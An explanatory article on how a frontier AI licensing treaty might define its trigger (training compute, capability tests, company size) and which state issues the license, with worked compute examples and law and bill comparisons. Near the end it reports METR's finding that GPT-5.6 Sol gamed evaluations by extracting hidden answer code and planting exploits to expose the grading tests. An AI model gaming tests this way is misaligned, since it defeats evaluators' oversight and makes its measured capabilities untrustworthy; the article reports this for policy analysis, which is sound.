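# Frontier AI licenses across borders: what triggers a license and which state issues it

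## The two questions a licensing treaty must answer

A frontier AI license is a state's prior permission, with conditions, to train or deploy one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. States already license nuclear reactors, airlines and satellite launches. Since 2023, researchers and politicians have proposed that states license frontier AI too, and some want a treaty requiring this because the models and the harm they can do cross borders. No such treaty is in force.

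*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers a workable definition of frontier AI as models trained on broad data to be useful across many tasks and capable enough to pose risks to public safety. The paper excludes systems that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a treaty that followed the paper would not require licenses for them.

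A licensing treaty must settle which activities need a license and which state issues it. The license trigger is the test for whether an activity needs a license. The jurisdictional basis is the link between a state and an activity that entitles the state to license that activity.

### Licenses and lighter duties

Most current bills on frontier AI impose something less than a license. Under a license, a company may not start until the government approves, whereas under a duty to notify, it may go ahead once it has sent its notice, even if the government does nothing. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, describes both as options for a treaty. States could require notice before anyone begins to train an advanced system, which would give governments time to meet and discuss precautions, or they could require approval from the other parties or a treaty body before training begins.

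Some regimes fall between notification and licensing. Under American merger law, companies report a large merger and then wait, usually for thirty days. If the authorities take no action in that time, the merger may proceed. A similar rule for AI training would delay a company without requiring anyone's consent, so it would still be a duty to notify, though a heavy one.

A duty to publish a safety plan requires the developer to explain how it will test a model and contain the risks. Outsiders can then compare its conduct with its promises, but nobody has to approve the plan. An audit adds an independent check. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that combines both duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the bill would give the government little power to block a model. Registered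 outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

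The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, would give the government more discretion. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers could still proceed until the Secretary had grounds to stop them.

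A license moves the burden of proof to the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), shows that researchers disagree about whether it belongs there. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence that a model is safe. Licensing fits Miotti and Wasil's view, but nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has said that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A licensing authority would therefore have to judge from incomplete tests, and some of its refusals would be mistakes. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way argues for mandatory vetting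 before release, with decisions that expire and that the government can reverse. These provisions would limit the damage from a wrong refusal.

A license can also apply to the company itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, which borrows from the supervision of national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would grant charters to smaller ones, and charters would need renewed approval every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which companies it would cover.

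### How a treaty binds a company

A treaty binds the states that join it but not other states, and it does not normally bind companies directly. Baker considers whether a treaty might impose duties on AI developers directly, but notes that this approach is less common in international law and concludes that states would probably still have to enforce those duties. Ordinarily, a state joins the treaty and its legislature passes a licensing statute that names an authority and sets penalties. Companies then apply to that authority for a license.

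Any of these steps can fail. If a state joins the treaty but never passes the statute, a developer on its territory that trains without a license breaks no law that the state's courts could apply. The state is in breach, and the other parties can complain to it or retaliate against it, but they have no case against the company.

Trager and colleagues build their proposal around this fact. Their International AI Organization would certify that states comply with common standards and leave firms to domestic regulators. In their view, governments with leading laboratories would worry less about technology leaking through foreign inspectors, and domestic regulators could respond quickly. States that license badly would face pressure through trade. Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips.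 The scheme governs how well a state licenses, but it works only if somebody has already settled which state should license a given model, which is hard when a developer spreads its work over several countries.

### Trigger and basis

The most common trigger in proposals is the amount of computation used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten trillion trillion of these operations.

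Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict text and other material from an enormous, broad collection of data, and gains general knowledge and skills by doing so. Post-training then refines the model with narrower material, such as sample answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Pre-training produces a file of parameters that a developer can copy to another data center, so the two stages need not happen in the same country. Scholefield and colleagues record a disagreement over whether a compute threshold should count only pre-training or both stages.

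A treaty could instead use a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do in tests, or a developer-based trigger, which depends on facts about the company, such as its revenue. The state issuing the license could be the host state, where the training hardware is located; the home state, whose nationality the developer has; or the market state, where people use the model.

States can agree on one of these questions and leave the other unsettled. Suppose that States X and Y both require a license for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company from X trains a model with 2×10²⁵ FLOP in a rented data center in Y. The run needs a license, but X may leave it to Y because the data center is in Y, while Y leaves it to X because the company is from X, so neither issues one. If both states instead claim the right to issue the license, the company needs two. Now suppose the states agree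 that the one hosting the data center issues the license, but X sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and Y at 10²⁶. A run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP then needs a license in X but not in Y, so a developer can avoid the license by renting machines in Y.

The proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review start controls at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. In the United States, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while a House bill of September 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

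### What international law lets a state regulate

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may often apply its law to conduct abroad, but it may not send police or inspectors there to enforce it without the host state's consent.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held, by its president's casting vote, that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. The court reasoned that a state could not exercise its power on another's territory without permission but had wide freedom to extend its laws to events elsewhere, and that the harm had fallen on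 a Turkish vessel. Lawyers today generally think states have less freedom than this, and expect a state to show a recognised link with whatever it regulates.

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction, and it lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The effects principle lets it regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home, and governments have quarrelled over it for decades. In 1945 an American appeals court used it to apply US antitrust law to an agreement foreign companies had made abroad to limit aluminium imports into the United States. Some states also claim a power to regulate foreign conduct that threatens their security, and a government alarmed by another country's AI models might well invoke it.

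General international law does not rank these links. When several states each have one, each may make rules for the same activity, and only an agreement between them can settle whose rules give way. States made such an agreement after *Lotus*. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the state whose flag a ship flies, or the state of the accused's nationality, may now prosecute a crew member over a collision on the high seas. This is an allocation rule, a treaty rule that determines which state acts when several could.

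A state can enforce a license only where it has physical or commercial reach. A host state can inspect a data center and shut it down. A home state can fine the company and prosecute directors who live there, and a market state can close its market. A state can also use its control over chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through data centers overseas. American officials have no authority inside those data centers, but they can withhold the next shipment of chips. US export licenses for these chips differ from frontier AI licenses because they permit a sale of hardware without settling what the buyer may train with it.

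### Where things stood in late 2026

The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, had no federal licensing law. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary.

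The administration may have been stricter in practice than in policy. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, says that in June the administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. If that is right, the government was using something close to a licensing power without a licensing statute.

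The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September, is the bill nearest to a true license. It would halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Companies would then need government authorization to develop or distribute such models, and approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not cover which state would control which developer. The Senate and House versions were both still in committee in November.

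Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with Trump still in the White House. AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain. The leading ideas it listed were safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules. These are lighter duties than a federal license, which looks less likely to come out of the next Congress.

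Governments do not appear to be negotiating any treaty text on licensing. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement recorded the agreement, and that Trump had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November. The accord it describes protects supply chains for chips and infrastructure and does not deal with licenses.

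Support is stronger outside the two leading powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr urge countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to require testing before deployment and independent audits for access to their combined markets. More than 30 political leaders have backed an international AI agency, and the essay identifies a summit in Geneva in June 2027 as the next opportunity to press the case.

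### The standard case

One invented developer is enough to test most of the rules that such a treaty might contain.

| State | What the developer does there | The state's role |
|---|---|---|
| A | Incorporates the company | Home state |
| B | Pre-trains the model with 6×10²⁵ FLOP | Host state for pre-training |
| C | Post-trains the model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP | Host state for post-training |
| D | Sells access to the finished model | Market state |

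All four states are parties to the treaty. The two runs total 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁵ covers either run alone, while a threshold of 10²⁶ covers the model only if somebody adds the runs together. Inspectors in B can examine the pre-training run but have no access to the machines in C, where the parameters arrive as a file. Regulators in D can examine the service on sale there. Those in A can demand the company's records and summon its directors, but they have no hardware on their territory to inspect.

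## Training compute as the trigger, and how it is counted

A license has to come before the activity it permits, so a company must be able to tell whether it needs one before training begins. Most facts about a model, such as its abilities and number of users, aren't known by then. Developers do know roughly how much computation a training run will take, because they have to reserve and budget for the chips in advance.

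### Why drafters choose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying the general-purpose models that regulators should examine. It is known early and easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

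Compute is useful as a trigger only because it correlates with capability. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data, falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Capability is more loosely linked to danger. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures matter more because more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

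The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with compute above a threshold. One of the two methods they describe for estimating a run's compute starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The Commission's worked examples assume half of peak speed and put the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the pre-training run in state B, at 6×10²⁵ FLOP, would occupy about 15,600 of these chips for ninety days, and a data center operator would almost certainly notice a run of that size.

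The other method starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the common dense type, which use every parameter on every piece of text, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training data. The six comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6×10²⁵ FLOP.

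Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. Among the small models in the Commission's examples, one with 600 million parameters took 1.3×10²³ FLOP, while another with 3.8 billion took only 7.5×10²² because its developer trained it on far less text.

The Commission expects a developer to estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it falls short, the developer must keep tracking the total in case later work pushes it over. California's transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, provides for a yearly review of its definitions. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the reviewers must consider whether a developer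 can tell before training that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### A filter for finding models

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold almost solely to identify models that deserve a closer look. Above the threshold, companies should notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. What they must do to reduce those risks should depend on the results. A state may impose precautions at the threshold, provided that it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Safeguards should not be set by FLOP count alone, because some models trained with enormous compute will be harmless and some trained with less will be dangerous.

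Applied to licensing, the argument supports using a threshold to decide who must apply. Whether the state grants the license, and on what conditions, would depend on evidence about the model. But Heim and Koessler had notification in mind, and requiring an unnecessary license is more harmful than requiring an unnecessary notice, which only adds some paperwork. A company waiting for a license may have to leave thousands of chips idle.

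The AI Act partly corrects for this. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model, exceptionally, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but it must prove this. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on the safeguards it has added, because the test is what the model could do without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A treaty could copy both corrections, though under a license the first would be useful only if the decision had a short deadline.

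Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give compute a much larger role in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards creating AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Their draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibits runs above 10²⁴ based on compute alone, with no option to apply for approval. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

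The disagreement is about testing. Heim and Koessler treat compute as a filter because they expect evaluations to sort the models it catches. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, regulators included, knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values, so no test result would justify letting the largest runs go ahead. A FLOP count is enough to refuse a license only for a reader who shares that view.

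A compute trigger also has to specify which models it covers, because a weather model or a chess program can use a great deal of compute without becoming a general-purpose system. The Commission's examples exclude both. They also exclude a speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, because it can only transcribe. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A treaty that set only a compute threshold would require licenses for weather models that exceeded it.

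### Pre-training alone or all training

A treaty that sets a license threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP must also specify which operations count toward it. The developer in the standard case uses 6×10²⁵ FLOP without post-training and 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP with it, so it needs a license only if the treaty counts post-training.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that the scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so nobody has shown that a total including post-training predicts performance. They add that post-training took little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training figure and about 14% in the largest case they knew. Measuring it would also be burdensome, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times.

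The argument about size is weaker now than when it was made. With post-training at 14%, the developer in the standard case would reach 6.8×10²⁵ FLOP, and the choice of rule would make no difference at a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers have since put far more compute into post-training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. Once post-training approaches the scale of pre-training, a count that excludes it misses almost half the compute.

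Under both enacted laws, compute used for fine-tuning counts toward the threshold along with the original training run. The AI Act's preamble includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) measures compute in "integer or floating-point operations" and includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Scher and colleagues express their limits as total training FLOP, which suggests that they would also count fine-tuning.

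If everything counts, the total may not pass the threshold until long after training began. The developer in the standard case is still 4×10²⁵ FLOP short when it finishes in B. The two laws address this by also counting planned compute. The Commission wants an estimate of the cumulative total before pre-training starts, and SB 53 covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" the stated amount of computing power. A treaty with similar wording would require this developer to apply before the run in B if it already planned the post-training. If it decided on the post-training later, it should have to apply before the run that would carry the total past 10²⁶.

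The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. This works well for a duty to monitor risk, but a license would be burdensome if every small update to a model above the threshold required a new application. The license could instead state how much total training compute the developer may use before it has to apply again.

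Compute estimates are also imprecise. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. In the standard case, an estimate of 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP could mean a true figure anywhere from 7.7×10²⁵ to 1.4×10²⁶, a range that includes the threshold. The treaty should therefore settle who bears the risk of an inaccurate estimate. If developers had to apply for a license whenever the upper end of their range passed the threshold, some would apply unnecessarily, but no state would have to argue about an estimate after the training run had finished.

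### When another company modifies the model

Suppose a customer obtains the finished model's parameters and trains them further on its own data. If every such change needed a license, thousands of ordinary businesses would have to apply. But a company that retrains a model heavily may produce something the first developer never assessed.

The Commission holds a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the standard case, a third is about 3.7×10²⁵ FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a model in the high-risk class. A company that spends 10²⁵ FLOP modifying the standard-case model would therefore become a regulated provider only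 if it could not determine or estimate the original figure. A treaty could remove this inconsistency by requiring every licensed developer to disclose its total training compute to the companies that receive its parameters, or at least to the state that licenses those companies.

The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would catch routine changes to the largest models. California considered a fixed threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3×10²⁵ operations or more. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the Commission's threshold of one third is 3.3×10²⁵, close to California's figure. For one trained with 10²⁷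 FLOP, it is 3.3×10²⁶, eleven times California's figure.

Neither figure is based on evidence about danger. The Commission chose one third because it expects modifications of this size to change a model's behaviour significantly, and it concedes that few are now that large. But post-training can add a great deal of capability with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that such improvements were worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A modification far below one third could therefore make a model much more capable, and a state that relied on the proportion would learn of it only through some other duty, such as incident reporting.

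SB 53's duties depend on how much computing power a person has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly modifies a licensed model would not have the first developer's computing power added to its own total. It is less clear how the wording applies when two companies build a model in turn and each does a large share of the work. A treaty could settle this by counting all the computing power used to train a model, whoever used it, and requiring whoever starts the run that crosses the threshold to apply for the license.

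### Training data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Generating this text can take a lot of compute, which the Commission counts toward the total unless the text is publicly available, since a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from anything else on the internet. The total includes compute spent on discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the 100 to find the 10.

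The total also excludes compute used for safety tests, which is sensible because counting it would discourage testing. Exploratory experiments that only teach the engineers something do not count either, nor do failed experiments whose results they throw away. But a developer that merges the parameters of several existing models must add up the compute that went into each.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model, is harder to count. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the teacher toward the new model's total. If it did, ten small models distilled from a teacher that took 5×10²⁶ FLOP would all be far above 10²⁶ because of a single run that a state had already licensed. But under the Commission's rule, a small model's count does not reflect the ability it inherits from the teacher. A treaty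 could address this without changing the count, by requiring developers to declare the teacher and letting the teacher's license set conditions for models distilled from it.

The definition in SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Within a single state, a regulator or court can fill such a gap, but under a treaty each party would fill it for itself, so the same threshold could produce different results. Suppose the agreed threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer uses 9×10²⁵ on training and 2×10²⁵ on generating private synthetic data. A party that follows the Commission's rule would count 1.1×10²⁶ and require a license, while a party that counts only the training runs would not.

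### Numerical precision

Computers store each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A 32-bit number is more precise than a 16-bit ("half precision") number, but a chip performs fewer 32-bit operations per second. A rule that counts operations treats the two the same unless it corrects for precision.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. SB 53 sets no rule on precision, which on a plain reading has the same effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts a run at its half-precision equivalent or its total number of operations, whichever is higher.

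If the conversion follows the number of bits, each 32-bit operation equals two at half precision, so a run of 6×10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic is equivalent to 1.2×10²⁴. This figure counts because it is higher than the plain total, and the run falls under the draft's prohibition above 10²⁴. Under the Commission's method the same run would count as 6×10²³, which in Scher and colleagues' scheme would mean approval and monitoring. If the developer performed the same number of operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the half-precision equivalent would be 3×10²³, and the higher plain total of 6×10²³ would count. The conversion can therefore raise a count but never lower it. "Equivalent" still needs a definition, so a treaty that used this rule should state the conversion factor.

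The more elaborate rule suits that draft, under which inspectors would verify compliance by tracking chips, because the half-precision equivalent is closer to the amount of work the chips could have done. It is less clear that it measures capability better, since doubling the width of the arithmetic does not double what a model learns. For a developer that reports its own estimate, the Commission's method is simpler and loses little.

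Applied to the standard case, the rules give these totals:

| Rule | Training that counts | Total if both runs use 16-bit arithmetic | Total if both runs use 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's proposal | Pre-training | 6×10²⁵ | 6×10²⁵ |
| European Commission's guidelines | All training | 1.1×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁶ |
| SB 53 | All training by the developer | 1.1×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁶ |
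| Scher and colleagues' draft | All training | 1.1×10²⁶ | 2.2×10²⁶ |

The totals in the last column differ by a factor of almost four, although the developer did exactly the same thing each time.

### How well compute tracks capability

Even an accurate count of training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model, which at that point brought larger gains for the money than another very large pre-training run. A license threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

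This is one pair of models, and OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, with compute growing again once OpenAI scaled up post-training on larger models. Across many models and several years, more compute has generally come with more capability. Still, the case shows that the correlation is too loose to rank two models with similar compute, and licensing decisions near a threshold concern such models.

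Compute at the time of use also makes training compute a weaker proxy for capability. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better with more time. The same model can therefore be mediocre on a small computing budget and impressive on a large one, while its training compute stays the same. The totals in the table leave this out, since they measure training. A treaty could not easily add it, because nobody knows in advance how much computation users will run on a model over its life. Drafters who worry about it would do better to fix the computing budget at which a licensing authority tests the model.

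Hooker (2024) concluded from problems of this kind that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks what a threshold is for. Their reply is fair if the threshold is used as a filter, because another test can find a model that the filter misses. It is weaker where the compute count alone decides the outcome, as it does above the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. They recognise the problem and would also restrict research that leads to better algorithms.

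### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. The central estimate equals a reduction of a little under threefold a year. They measured how well models predicted text, so the estimate leaves out most gains from post-training. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used a method that places many benchmarks on one scale and estimated faster progress. The newer estimate is broadly consistent with the earlier work but still very uncertain.

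If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match the 10²⁶ FLOP run two years later with about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP. At sixfold, which the newer estimates allow, it would need about 2.8×10²⁴, and at the slow end of the 2024 range, 3×10²⁵. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but all are far below the original threshold. If states had chosen 10²⁶ because they feared what a model of that scale could do, most developers able to build an equally capable model would by then need no license.

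Some models near the frontier already appear to have been trained with about half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or less. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴. They regard both as close to the frontier of their time.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute in large training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, developers who train at 10²⁶ FLOP today would reach 1.6×10²⁷ in two years, and other developers' training runs would grow too. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a commentary for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The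 European Commission had not committed to one, although according to its *General FAQ* it must adjust the threshold when technology requires.

These pressures push the threshold in opposite directions, and which one states should follow depends on why they chose it. States that want to license every model with a certain dangerous ability have to lower the threshold as methods improve, but they have to raise it if they want to license only the few most advanced developers. Heim and Koessler add that society may adapt, for instance by improving its defences against cyberattacks, so that an ability that once justified a license no longer does. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

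One possible replacement is effective compute, which multiplies the raw count by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP two years after the base year, and the threshold is 10²⁶ effective FLOP. If progress has been threefold a year, the run counts as 1.8×10²⁶ and needs a license. At sixfold it counts as 7.2×10²⁶. At the slow end of the 2024 range it counts as only 6.6×10²⁵ and needs no license. States that adopted effective compute would have to agree on a single published rate of progress and apply it even while researchers disputed it.

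## Capability tests and company size as triggers

Effective compute is only an estimate of what a model can do. A capability trigger requires a license when a model scores above a set level on direct tests of its abilities. A treaty might cover any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, or any that can finish programming work that takes a skilled engineer 24 hours.

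The case for using a capability test as a trigger is that harm comes from what a model does, however its developer built it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics. A coding test would have identified it, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says California's vetoed SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, would almost certainly have missed it.

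A capability trigger also needs less upkeep than a compute trigger. States would not have to lower it as algorithms improve, because it would still cover a model that reached the same capability with a tenth of the compute. A weather model would need no exemption, because it would not have the capabilities that trigger a license.

### Testing a model that does not exist yet

In the standard case, B must decide on a training license before the 6×10²⁵ FLOP run begins, when there is no model to test.

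In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues want states to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. States could write that capability limit directly into the treaty if developers could predict what a training run would produce. Developers cannot yet do this, so the draft limits FLOP instead.

Scaling laws let developers forecast the result of a full training run from smaller runs. Suppose the developer in the standard case trains trial models with 6×10²², 6×10²³ and 6×10²⁴ FLOP, and each tenfold step removes a fifth of the loss that training can still remove. The developer can then expect the full run to remove about another fifth. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), this regularity has let regulators roughly predict the advance a new model will bring, but the period in which scale drove progress may be ending. The forecast also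 covers only how well the model will predict text, while a licensing authority wants to know whether the model could break into a power company's network. And because it is based on pre-training alone, it is of little use for predicting abilities that the 5×10²⁵ FLOP of post-training in C might add.

B could instead license the run in stages. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers could examine one at the end of each stage. Training could continue during the tests at the developer's own risk, so the chips would not sit idle. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, and that some may be indeterminate until training ends. A model fresh from pre-training may also fail at tasks that it will manage after a few weeks of post-training. A state could allow for this with a margin, though for now the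 size of that margin would be a guess. If the limit for finished models were 24 hours of an engineer's work, for example, the state could halt a run for review once a checkpoint managed eight hours.

Another option is to license training and release separately. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists advance approvals and "release gate regulation" as separate steps for national regulators, and proposes that an international agency harmonise the national regimes. The training license could then depend on what the state knows beforehand, such as planned compute and security, and the release license on tests of the finished model.

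A capability test due by release comes early enough only if the danger begins at release, and it often begins sooner. Rosen and O'Brien point out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that companies first use their most capable models internally, often long before release, and never release some of them. A treaty that relied on capability tests should therefore require them before the developer's own staff start using the model.

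### Scoring the test

Even a finished model can be hard to score. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, reports its results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A time horizon looks well suited to a treaty because it is one number in a familiar unit.

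In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how one counts the cheating attempts.

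| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | License needed above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Yes |

Suppose a treaty has States X and Y both require a license for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. X follows METR's standard method and counts cheating as failure, while Y counts every answer that passes, even if the model cheated. The same test data could then put a model below the threshold in X and above it in Y, so its developer would need a license only in Y.

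Neither state is plainly wrong, because the scoring rule would have to depend on the danger that the treaty addresses. A stolen answer is no evidence that a model can take over engineering or research, but a model that breaks into the testing system to read hidden code has demonstrated that it can hack. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the parties would need to standardize that wording too.

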